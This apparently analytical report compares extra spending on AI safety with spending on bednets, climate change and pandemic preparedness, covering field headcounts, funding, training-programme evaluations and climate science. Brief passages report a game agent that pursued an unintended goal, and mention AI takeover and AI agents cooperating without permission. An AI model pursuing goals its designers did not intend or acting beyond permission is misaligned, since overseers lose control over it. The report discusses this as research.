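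But many moral questions can wait longer than the strategic ones. People do not have to decide this decade how to use distant galaxies, provided that nobody claims them first. Forethought suggests an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to think with the help of better AI advice.

A few moral questions need answers before AI advice is available, because the answers determine what kind of adviser people get. Developers write specifications of how their models should behave, and these have to cover unusual cases with high stakes. For example, developers must decide how likely it must be that an American president's order violates the Constitution before an AI system should refuse it. An adviser that tells politicians what they want to hear would also be of little use on the larger questions. Even an honest adviser helps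 only if people listen to it, and Forethought points out that officials already choose their human advisers largely for loyalty, personal acquaintance and shared ideology.

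## What early field-building has produced, and how neglected the field remains

Carlsmith advises training researchers now, which assumes that AI safety is short of them. Premise 5 makes the broader claim that an extra unit of resources does more good in AI safety than in other causes. One common reason for believing this is that the field is neglected, but it has grown so fast that its neglect needs checking.

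### Counting the people

About 1,100 full-time-equivalent people worked in AI safety, according to a count from September 2025. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, policy and advocacy. The same author had counted about 400 people for 2022, including 300 in technical research. For the newer count, the author searched for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The list has 70 technical organisations and 45 others.

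This method misses people who work on safety elsewhere, such as academics who call themselves machine-learning researchers, and it misses many Chinese groups. Some entries are doubtful too. The list has ten people at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there estimates 18. It has 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but a staff member there thinks perhaps a quarter of the work is relevant to transformative AI. About half of the non-technical staff are at organisations that existed before 2022, so some of the apparent fivefold growth may come from listing more organisations.

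The biggest uncertainty is how many people at the AI companies work on safety. In a March 2026 column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Bloomberg's Parmy Olson counted 373 at four leading developers, or 3.4% of their staff. She didn't define a safety role, and the definition makes a large difference. Reports put OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200, whereas the September count includes 25 people there.

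### Counting the money

In 2021, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that the only major foundation focused on the problem spent under $30 million a year on it. That foundation, now Coefficient Giving, expects to commit more than 30 times as much in 2026. Most of the other figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who funds the field. The 2025 figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which sorts the fund's 89 recommended organisations by cause, based on a look at their websites.

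| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | over $1 billion | its own totals for technical safety, security and field-building |
| Longview, which advises large donors | over $60 million | about $354 million | for 2026, the increase in its published total by June, doubled |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | $100 million | its stated plan |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $29 million | $20–40 million | for 2025, 86% of $34 million; for 2026, its plan for all causes |

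The figures total about $440 million for 2025 and $1.5 billion for 2026. The 2026 total relies on plans and on doubling one half-year figure, and some money may be counted twice if one funder passes it through another. It also omits smaller donors and most of Coefficient Giving's policy grants. Those grants are hard for outsiders to count, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* could use only the ones that Coefficient Giving makes public. Even so, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a minor funder by today's standards, gave about as much to AI work in 2025 as the one major foundation did when Greaves and MacAskill were writing.

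For governments, staff numbers are easier to compare than budgets. The September count lists 75 people at the UK's AI Security Institute, 50 at the European AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Together, these 135 people make up about an eighth of the field. None of the three bodies existed in its present form five years ago.

Spending on AI development is far larger than this year's philanthropic spending on safety. In a passage that Ord quotes, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in January 2025 that making AI smarter than almost all humans would take "tens of billions of dollars (at least)". Even $20 billion would be 13 times the philanthropic total. The comparison exaggerates the imbalance somewhat, since companies also fund safety work, and research that is mostly thinking costs much less than chips.

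### Which early work lasted

The clearest technical success is learning from human feedback. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip without anyone writing a formula for a good one. A person compared about 900 pairs of short clips, each time choosing the one that looked more like a backflip. The system learned to predict those choices and then to behave in ways it predicted the person would prefer. Five years later, OpenAI used the same approach to turn a model that only continued text into ChatGPT.

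Another lasting idea is that AI systems can learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always sat at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right. It had kept its skills but pursued a goal its designers did not intend, and its behaviour in training had given no sign of this. Former participants in AI Safety Camp, a short research programme for newcomers, helped write the paper reporting the experiment.

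Other early work has been less useful because it assumed a different kind of AI. MIRI spent years on the mathematics of idealised agents, which have a precisely stated goal and can reason about their own code. Engineers instead build today's language models by training them on enormous amounts of text, and nobody can read a model's goals from its code. Ord notes that nine years ago neither large language models nor the transformer design they depend on existed. MIRI ended its technical research in 2024 and turned to advocacy. Its researchers can fairly say that they wanted to understand advanced agents in general rather than predict how engineers would build the first ones, and that a sufficiently capable system may yet resemble their models. But hardly anyone uses their results to make current systems safer.

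This is roughly what one would expect from nearsightedness. The human-feedback and coin experiments both tested existing systems, and their lessons carried over to systems built later. The theory of idealised agents had nothing to be tested against. But the sample is small, and it is easy to pick out the successes in hindsight.

AI governance has grown much as Ord describes since Allan Dafoe set out to found the field about ten years ago. On Google Scholar, 45 researchers listed it as an interest in 2022, and more than 300 did by 2025. The field has made less progress on its central question. Muehlhauser thought several years of work on intermediate goals had brought only a little clarity. Governments can now hire experienced people, though these people still disagree about what governments should do.

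It is also hard to say how much of this growth the field-builders caused. Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2025) that it "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. The staff estimates show slow growth in technical work until about 2020 and rapid growth since. Governance work accelerated around 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Early grants may have prepared people to take advantage of the sudden interest, or the interest might have created much the same field without the grants.

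### What one training programme achieved

AI Safety Camp is one of the few programmes to have published an outside assessment. Its organisers commissioned the study from Arb Research, a consultancy whose directors are former camp participants. In it, Holton and Yagudin (2024) mainly try to estimate how many safety researchers would not have joined the field without the camp.

Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth AI Safety Camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing relevant beforehand but published something on AI or AI safety afterwards, not counting their camp project or work that followed from it. Some of the 21 had already done research in AI or a related field, so they were probably moving towards such work anyway. Removing them left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

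Holton and Yagudin also surveyed participants from all the camps. Only 24 of about 249 replied, and four of them said the camp had been pivotal. That is 17% of those who replied, but 1.6% of all participants if the camp was pivotal for none of the others. Holton and Yagudin estimated the true rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. At that rate, with about 100 participants a year and a budget between $60,000 and $300,000, each additional researcher would cost between $6,000 and $60,000, and their middle estimates are $12,000 and $30,000. For comparison, they put the cost of supporting an existing researcher for a year at about $80,000. If the true rate were 1.6%, an additional researcher would cost roughly $37,000 to $187,000.

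The weak point is the step from 21 people to eight. Holton and Yagudin judged from each person's history what that person would have done without the camp, but they had no comparison group of similar people who hadn't attended. As they point out, people apply because they already care about AI safety, so some of the eight might have entered the field another way. They also didn't assess the quality of the new researchers' work.

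BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, used another method and got a similar answer. It compared what 342 people had planned when they applied in 2022 with what they did later. The number working roughly full-time on AI safety rose from 18 to 123, but 85 of the 105 newcomers had already intended to enter the field. BlueDot thinks most of the other 20, about 6% of the whole group, would not be working in the field without the course. It also believes the course helped the 85 enter sooner, which could matter a lot if little time remains.

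Evidence about what training programmes achieve is weaker than it needs to be. A 2026 audit of 17 programmes found that none had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants, although most programmes reject a large majority of applicants and keep their scores and contact details. The auditor proposed comparing people just above the cutoff with those just below it, arguing that small differences in score are mostly noise. A senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers support this, since the two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

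Some people who run these programmes object that most of the benefit comes from a few exceptional participants, whom a comparison of borderline applicants would miss. They may be right about the total benefit, but exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A donor could still learn from the borderline comparison whether to pay for a larger intake, which is what premise 5 is about.

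The type of programme also matters. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates the extra research that different schemes produce, adjusted for quality and for what students would have done otherwise. A million dollars yields an estimated 340 research years when spent on stipends for undergraduate researchers, 170 when paid directly to an established scientist, 140 when spent on student groups, and 4.7 when spent on the Atlas programme, which cost $9 million. These estimates come with many caveats, but if the ranking is even roughly right, some field-building did far less good than paying for research directly would have.

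### Whether the research has done harm

These estimates assume that more safety research is good. Critics dispute this in three ways.

They argue, first, that safety research makes AI more capable and easier to sell. The obvious example is learning from human feedback, which made chatbots pleasant and obedient enough for the public to use. People in the field still disagree about whether it has been good or bad for safety. If each further year of alignment work lowers the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, as in the guess discussed earlier, and human feedback brought advanced AI a year closer, it would have to lower the risk by more than a point to make up for the lost year.

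The defence is that companies would have developed the method anyway, since they want systems that do what customers ask. Mainly for this reason, one ranking of research areas by how much they help to prevent an existential catastrophe gives preference learning, the broader subject, only one out of ten. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gets eight. But if safety researchers are less to blame because human feedback would have arrived at about the same time without them, it is also not much of a success for early field-building.

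*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* and the discussion below it take up another charge, that safety teams reassure the public and attract idealistic staff while the companies carry on as before. One complaint is that 80,000 Hours' job listings send readers straight to vacancies at the leading companies without preparing them for what they may be joining. A commenter replies by asking whether it would be better if nobody at those companies worked on safety. Others add that safety staff can find out what the companies are doing, influence colleagues over lunch and blow the whistle if necessary. These benefits are plausible, but they depend on staff willing to speak and managers willing to listen. Settling the matter would require knowing how cautious the companies, and how worried the public, would have been without safety teams.

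The most serious charge is that concern about safety helped create the race. OpenAI's founders said in 2015 that they wanted advanced AI to benefit everyone, and in 2017 Open Philanthropy granted it $30 million. In 2021 a group who thought safety needed more attention left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Both companies now compete to build the most powerful systems. This is an example of DiGiovanni's worry that a movement can backfire in ways its founders don't foresee.

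Supporters reply that Google and others would have built such systems regardless, and that it is better to have worried people among the leaders. They can point to published safety work such as Chen and colleagues' experiment at Anthropic. But even a company with good intentions adds competition, which makes it harder for anyone to slow down. Both sides are relying on judgement, because nobody can test how the past decade would have gone without OpenAI and Anthropic.

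Training programmes also supply the companies with some capabilities researchers, though apparently not many. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a mentoring programme's survey of the new researchers it had trained, three people said they worked on AI capabilities. Two worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and one of them also did alignment work. The third helped safety-related start-ups. Fewer than half of the former participants answered, so there may be others.

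Money now also ties the field to the AI companies. TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Paying out a tenth each year would mean $37 billion in new annual giving across all causes. TNW worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on their share prices. Some funders are trying to limit this conflict. According to Manifund, a charitable funding platform, Coefficient Giving has arranged for the Against Malaria Foundation to benefit from certain equity investments, so that Coefficient's own AI policy grants don't depend on how the companies perform.

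There is good evidence that safety research has sometimes sped up AI, though nobody knows by how much. The founding of two leading companies may have sped it up more than any paper did. That is a strong reason not to help start another such company, but a weaker reason to refuse a doctoral student a grant today, because the companies already exist and one more student will hardly change how fast they develop AI.

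### What growth does to the argument

If returns diminish, successful field-building makes the next contribution less valuable. If returns to each year's spending are logarithmic, Coefficient Giving's move from about $30 million a year to $1 billion would cut the effect of an extra dollar to about one thirty-third of its 2021 level.

The table shows the $1 billion calculation with this cut applied, assuming that Greaves and MacAskill were right about what money could do in 2021.

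| Who counts, and the risk | Lives per $100 in 2021 | Lives per $100 now |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ future people, 0.1% | 100 | 3 |
| 8 billion living people, 10% | 0.8 | 0.024 |
| 8 billion living people, 1% | 0.08 | 0.0024 |
| *Bednets* | *0.025* | *0.025* |

For a longtermist who accepts the restricted estimate of the future population, the case for AI safety is still 120 times as strong as the case for bednets. For someone who counts only living people and thinks the risk is 10%, AI safety used to have a 32-fold advantage, but bednets are now very slightly ahead. On these assumptions, the field's growth has made premise 5 depend more on longtermism, although higher estimates of the risk have made it depend less.

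The cut could be too large. If what matters is the total work done before AI arrives, as in Cotton-Barratt's direct-value model, a donor in 2021 should already have allowed for the growth she expected. Only unexpected growth lowers the value of her dollar. Much of the growth was probably unexpected, but not all of it.

A large enough rise in the risk would offset the field's growth. The median AI researcher's estimate of the risk doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but Coefficient Giving's commitments have risen about sixfold since 2024. The higher estimate may only mean that researchers have noticed a danger that already existed.

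Companies build more powerful AI systems every year, which may increase the need for safety research, but in the logarithmic model a greater need doesn't by itself make extra work more valuable. If the whole range of plausible difficulty shifts up tenfold, the chance of success falls, but an extra year of research adds exactly as much to that chance as before, as long as total work stays within the range. A growing need does raise the value of extra work if it brings new problems, on which people have done little so far. Large groups of AI agents that cooperate without permission may be one such problem. Someone who works on a new problem gets the high returns of an early contributor, even though the field as a whole is no longer small.

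### Where people are still scarce

Funding has also grown much faster than the number of people able to use it. Coefficient Giving is encouraging its grantees to spend more on computing and salaries, which can increase spending without adding many researchers. It also says that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money received in two years.

The field is probably least short of junior researchers. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so even more people are interested. Employers lack both experienced researchers who can supervise newcomers and managers who can run a research team without being its best scientist. Until there are more supervisors and managers, another cohort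 of beginners may mostly compete for the same jobs.

Computer security specialists are scarce, and few programmes train them. In governance, employers seem to want people who combine technical knowledge with policy experience, as well as seasoned political operators, although there is little public evidence on this. Growing organisations also struggle to find the senior operations staff they need in order to take on more researchers.

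Grantmakers are especially scarce, with only a few dozen working on AI safety worldwide. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One new employee would handle as much money as the whole foundation spent on AI safety each year when Greaves and MacAskill made their remark. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the opportunity. If the post is right that the money would otherwise sit unspent for another year, a person with good judgement can now do far more for the field than a typical donor.

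Some subjects are thinly staffed too. The September count has about 120 people on interpretability and 100 on testing models for dangerous abilities, though it lists each organisation under one heading, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability specialists. Only eight people still work on the theory of idealised agents, which may be reasonable given that work's record. It is harder to justify having only two on "lock-in risk", the danger that a bad regime or set of values becomes permanent. Forethought's staff of about eight study related questions, but even with them the group is tiny for a danger that makes up half of premise 1.

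## Comparison with climate change

This report has so far compared spending an extra dollar on AI safety only with spending it on malaria bednets. Climate change is a harder test of premise 5 because it also threatens people who don't exist yet. One defence of the premise is that climate policy already has a clear goal and known means, so an extra dollar there mostly funds action, whereas in AI safety it mostly improves understanding. Even if that is true, it shows only that AI safety is the better place for research money, since action on a well-understood problem can do a great deal of good.

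### What climate policy can measure

Climate policy aims to cut net emissions, which are the greenhouse gases people release minus those they remove from the air. Emissions are physically linked to harm, since carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere and warming depends mostly on the total released over time. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran a simple climate model on climate scientists' seven newest scenarios. The table gives his results for four of them.

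| Scenario | Carbon dioxide added, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming by 2100 | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments roll back climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3°C | 2.6–4.4°C |
| Today's policies continue | 2,814 | 2.9°C | 2.2–3.9°C |
| Governments tighten policies quickly | 673 | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.7°C |
| Emissions fall as fast as is plausible | 310 | 1.6°C | 1.1–2.5°C |

Across these scenarios, each extra trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide comes with roughly half a degree of warming. If a programme can keep a tonne out of the air for $100, then $1 billion prevents ten million tonnes of emissions, or about five millionths of a degree of warming. Other people can check every step of this calculation. The $1 billion calculation for AI safety is harder to check because it rests on a guess that the money would prevent 1% of catastrophes, and nobody has a unit for measuring that.

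Climate policy also has a recognised scientific authority in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the published research. Governments approve its summaries line by line. The International AI Safety Report does a similar job for AI, but it has no unit of measurement equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide.

Many of the necessary solutions are also ready to use, according to *Funding trends 2024* (2025) from ClimateWorks, a foundation that supports climate work. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) reports that electricity from new solar panels cost about 90% less in 2024 than in 2010, and battery storage cost 93% less.

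Climate donors at least know that lower emissions mean less warming, even if nobody can say exactly how much harm that avoids. In AI governance, the experts Muehlhauser talked to could not agree on whether slower AI progress would make an existential catastrophe more or less likely.

### Disputes about the goal

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. The 1.5°C limit is now almost certainly out of reach. In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme found no realistic way to stay under it, according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. To do so, the world could emit only another 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onwards, and it emits about 40 billion a year.

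People disagree about how to respond to warming beyond 1.5°C. WRI's *UNEP Report Warns World is Soon to Exceed 1.5°C* (2026) stresses that temperatures could fall again if people eventually removed more carbon dioxide than they emitted. Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) objects that UNEP hardly mentions phasing out fossil fuels.

Climate policy has measurable targets, even though countries are not on track to meet them. UNEP calculates that staying within 2°C would require emissions to fall by about 35% by 2035, and that current national pledges would cut them by 12–15%. AI governance has no comparable target against which to measure a shortfall. Forecasts of warming under current policies also agree fairly well. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) gives 2.8°C, Hausfather gives 2.9°C, and UNEP's newer figure is about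 2.6°C, as reported in Balkan Green Energy News' *UNEP 1.5°C warming threshold to be exceeded within the next few years*. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

Physics can determine a total for emissions, but not who should get to emit them. Countries could divide the remaining 130 billion tonnes by population or by current emissions, or subtract what each has already released. A country with 4% of the world's people and 12% of its emissions would get 5.2 billion tonnes under the first rule and 15.6 billion under the second. Under the third, it might have used up its share decades ago. The new scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) are not designed to cover different assumptions about justice.

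Solar geoengineering is even more contentious. The best-known version would spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu et al., 2022) cites an analysis in which the biggest danger is "termination shock", the abrupt return of the hidden warming if something interrupted the spraying. Geoengineering's typical outcome might be better than the warming it offsets, but its worst outcome might be worse. People who accept the same climate model could therefore disagree about using the technology if some judge it by the likely result and others by the worst.

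Climate policy is not much clearer than AI governance on questions like these. Despite these disputes, it still has the advantage of measurement and of knowing that lower emissions help.

### Whether scientists have neglected the worst cases

Climate science looks most like AI safety in its study of extreme outcomes, which longtermists care about most. Kemp and colleagues call the possibility of warming causing global collapse or human extinction "dangerously underexplored". The IPCC has noted that few studies estimate the total effects of 3°C or more, and none of its fourteen special reports covered catastrophic warming. Kemp and colleagues blame the Paris limits, which drew attention to lower temperatures, and a culture in which scientists try not to sound alarmist.

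Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that catastrophic outcomes deserve study but think researchers already overemphasise them. Two extreme scenarios that many experts now consider implausible made up about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. Kemp and colleagues also based their maps on a scenario in which the world of 2100 still relies heavily on coal and has no climate policy. Burgess and colleagues worry that more work on implausible futures would crowd out work on more likely ones.

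Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. A high-emissions scenario specifies what people emit, and a study can use one without examining whether societies would collapse. Moderate emissions could also cause very high temperatures if the Earth responds more strongly than expected, and moderate warming could be catastrophic if societies are fragile.

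Kemp and colleagues use simple arithmetic to show how small climate risks add up. They list five things that could go badly: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. If each independently has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. But the 99% is an assumption, and at 99.9% the result would be about 0.5%. Kemp and colleagues also say that the five are not independent. If failures tend to occur together, the total with the 99% figure would be lower than 5%, though no lower than 1%. The calculation is no better as an estimate than the guesses people make about AI.

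The 2026 scenarios partly support each side. Van Vuuren and colleagues now judge the emissions in the old extreme scenario implausible because renewable energy has become cheap and governments have adopted climate policies. Their highest scenario has about half the total emissions of the old one. It falls between the scenario that Burgess and colleagues proposed as a plausible upper end and the one that Kemp and colleagues used. But the World Climate Research Programme warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that even this scenario could bring more than 4°C of warming by 2100.

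Van Vuuren and colleagues also call plausibility "a subjective judgment" and decline to assign probabilities to their scenarios. So even climate scientists, who study a well-understood physical system and have decades of data, cannot say how likely the worst cases are. Someone who funds research on those cases is paying for a better understanding of them, much as a donor to AI safety is paying for a better understanding of AI risk.

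### Lasting damage and the risk of extinction

Some longtermists who favour AI safety also recommend work on climate change. Greaves and colleagues argue that a warmer world could slow economic growth and leave civilisation poorer indefinitely, and could permanently destroy species and coral reefs. These would be persistent states, which the world tends to stay in once it enters them.

Climate change can do lasting damage to nature. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that coral reefs have already passed their tipping point and may stop functioning as ecosystems within a decade. Kemp and colleagues describe a model of the West Antarctic ice sheet in which warming of about 2°C sets off ice loss, and the sheet does not regain its present shape even if temperatures return to present levels.

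Slower growth is a weaker example, because the harm is permanent only if later generations never catch up. If every economy eventually reaches the same physical limits, slower growth only causes a delay, and the gap closes. Burgess and colleagues cite projections that warming of 2.1–3.5°C would cost between 2% and 15% of world output in 2100. Income per person would still more than double in most countries, even in a pessimistic growth scenario.

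Small losses can matter a lot if they last. If every future century would otherwise be equally good, and climate damage makes each one 0.1% worse, the loss is as bad in expectation as a 0.1% chance of extinction today. Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from climate change is also 0.1%. The longtermist case for climate work could therefore rest on lasting damage as much as on extinction. But the damage would have to last as long as humanity does, and later generations might bring back lost species or find other things to value in their place.

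*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) explains that researchers still dispute whether warming could cause extinction directly. Ord and MacAskill both think the direct risk is very low. Scientists have not ruled out that low clouds over the ocean would break up at very high levels of carbon dioxide, adding another 8°C. The lower emissions in the new scenarios make those levels harder to reach this century.

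Kemp and colleagues put more weight on indirect routes. Warming might help to start a war, spread disease or cause food shortages in several regions at once. It might also leave civilisation too weak to recover from some other disaster. These effects could easily outweigh the direct risk. Ord puts existential risk from all causes at one in six over the century. If climate change made that total 1% larger, it would add about 0.17 percentage points, which is more than his figure for climate catastrophe. Nobody knows whether the true increase is 0.1%, 1% or 10%.

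Even with this addition, climate change would account for less than 0.3%, compared with Ord's 10% for AI. The ranking would hold even if the direct risk from climate change were two or three times his estimate, but it could change if the indirect effects were very large or if his figure for AI were much too high.

### What an extra dollar does in a crowded field

Abraham and colleagues put global climate finance at just over $2 trillion in 2024 and about $2.06 trillion in 2025. They think the world will need at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035. Their total covers many kinds of investment, including about $330 billion that households spent on items such as electric cars and heat pumps. The total is a poor measure of how much people spend for the sake of the climate, because a family that buys an electric car does so mostly for transport.

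Philanthropic funding is a fairer basis for comparison with AI safety. Foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, or about 2.1% of all charitable giving, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). This climate funding was roughly eight to twelve times the known philanthropic total for AI safety in 2026.

If AI risk and climate change were equally important and equally solvable, with logarithmic returns to spending, an extra dollar would do eight to twelve times as much good in AI safety as in climate change. But the size of each problem also matters, however much governments have already spent on it. If climate change were ten times as important as AI risk, an extra dollar would do about the same amount of good in either field.

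Climate spending also doesn't always have diminishing returns. Early purchases of solar panels helped lower their price, so a dollar spent on solar power in 2024 bought about ten times as much electricity as in 2010. The lower prices have also made donors less necessary, because commercial investors now build solar farms for profit.

Climate finance is also spread very unevenly. Nearly 95% of the finance for cutting emissions goes to energy, transport and buildings. In 2024, industry received $29 billion, and projects to help people adapt to a warmer climate received $64 billion. Abraham and colleagues want public money to move away from technologies that private investors will fund anyway. A donor who looks for underfunded areas may find opportunities far better than average. Similarly, a donor to AI safety might achieve more by funding work on lock-in risk than by funding another fellowship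 for beginners.

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, runs a climate fund that granted $40 million in 2025, according to its *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025*. When Breakthrough Energy, a large climate organisation, closed its climate programme, the fund provided $3.5 million as the main funding to launch a replacement effort on innovation. The fund prefers projects that would help in several possible futures, especially futures where progress is most needed. Nobody can count the tonnes of emissions that such a grant will prevent. Climate money typically buys things like solar panels and electric cars, but a donor looking for the best use of one more dollar often has to judge politics and future technology, as in AI safety.

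### What early climate research achieved

Climate science is also a test of premise 4, because researchers started it long before governments used the results. In 1958 the chemist Charles David Keeling began continuous measurements of carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Within a few years his measurements showed that the concentration was rising. In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the concentration would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. Governments set up the IPCC in 1988. They signed a climate treaty without binding limits on emissions in 1992, then agreed to binding limits for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which took effect in 2005.

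The early work has held up well. The IPCC's best estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is still 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C. Forty years of further research roughly halved the width of Charney's range without changing its central estimate. Most of what a government needed to know to act was available before the IPCC existed.

Keeling's record is also a clear example of what Ord calls serial depth. A thirty-year record takes thirty years to collect, and adding instruments later cannot shorten that. Late starters could have recovered part of the record from air bubbles in polar ice, which preserve samples of the old atmosphere, but direct measurements are more precise and harder to dispute. Nearsightedness also did little damage, because Keeling did not have to foresee carbon taxes or electric cars for his measurements to be useful.

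But the research did not make governments act quickly. Kemp and colleagues recall that a 1988 conference in Toronto declared that the ultimate consequences of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war", yet the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and emissions are still rising. Even a clear scientific correction can be misused for political ends. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, reports that when Van Vuuren and colleagues retired the old extreme scenario, the American president claimed that a UN committee had admitted its projections were wrong.

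Current policies point to about 1.7°C less warming than the old worst-case scenario. Hausfather attributes only around 0.7°C of that difference to progress, since the worst case was never very likely. Much of this progress came from cheap solar, wind and batteries, helped by early government support. Climate science gave governments a reason to pay for these technologies, but engineers and manufacturers had to make them cheap.

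The climate timetable supports starting early on AI safety, but it also suggests that an early start may not be enough. Binding emissions limits took effect 47 years after Keeling began measuring atmospheric carbon dioxide. Counting 47 years from 2000, when Yudkowsky founded his institute, gives 2047, nine years after Ord's median date for transformative AI. Governments have moved faster on AI in some ways, and several set up official safety bodies within a few years of ChatGPT's release. Late action may also be worth less in AI, because a safety method that arrives after an AI takeover is useless, whereas each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided helps a little whenever it happens.

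Climate science is an easy precedent to pick because its early findings proved right. During the same decades, other researchers who were also looking far ahead at a global danger forecast catastrophic overpopulation. Burgess and colleagues note that these forecasts were wrong and contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries, including under China's one-child policy. The forecasts did harm because governments acted on them, whereas Keeling's carbon dioxide measurements would have been useful even if the danger had turned out to be small. Early tests of how AI systems behave are closer to Keeling's work, although their results go out of date sooner because AI systems change much faster than the atmosphere. Early predictions of AI's effects on the world carry more risk of doing harm as the population forecasts did, especially when someone proposes drastic measures based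 on them.

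## Comparison with pandemic preparedness

Pandemic preparedness is a closer rival to AI safety than climate change is. Ord's estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics is a third of his figure for AI and more than thirty times his figure for climate change. People in the field also agree that they want to prevent outbreaks, detect early any that occur and stop them from spreading. Sharing those aims doesn't require a theory of the good society. For premise 5 to hold, an extra dollar must do more good in AI safety than in pandemic preparedness, which has similar stakes and a much clearer goal.

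No known disease could kill everyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, explain that such a disease would have to reach remote populations, overcome rare genetic resistance and get past every treatment. In nature, deadlier germs also often spread less easily. But some diseases kill nearly everyone they infect, others have reached almost every community on Earth, and someone might deliberately combine such traits. The Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after European diseases arrived. States ran biological weapons programmes for most of the twentieth century, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought such weapons to cause human extinction. Such groups have so far lacked the skill. In another paper, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Future Humanity Institute releases three papers biorisks*,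 Millett and Snyder-Beattie attribute the vast majority of catastrophic biological risk to human action.

### Measures that already exist

Several of the main defences against pandemics work even when the disease is new. A good respirator filters out most airborne particles, whatever germ they carry. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample and look for anything unfamiliar, instead of testing for one disease at a time. Vaccine makers can keep a general template ready and adapt it to a new virus. Nearsightedness is less of a problem here than in AI safety, because a donor can fund protection without predicting which germ will come.

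Governments can also make it harder to build a dangerous germ. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can check both the sequence and the customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when scientists showed that they could make poliovirus chemically. Companies began screening voluntarily in the following years. In 2024, the government made screening by suppliers a condition of its life-sciences research funding, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the American health department's preparedness office.

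A stricter policy replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers, who must verify their customers and screen orders with software that a government institute has tested. Laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse any job that the software has not approved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it does not cover privately funded laboratories, and NTI wants Congress to extend it to the whole market. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, says Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is also worried that the rules do not apply outside the United States or to machines already in use. The United Kingdom, the European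 Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to American customers.

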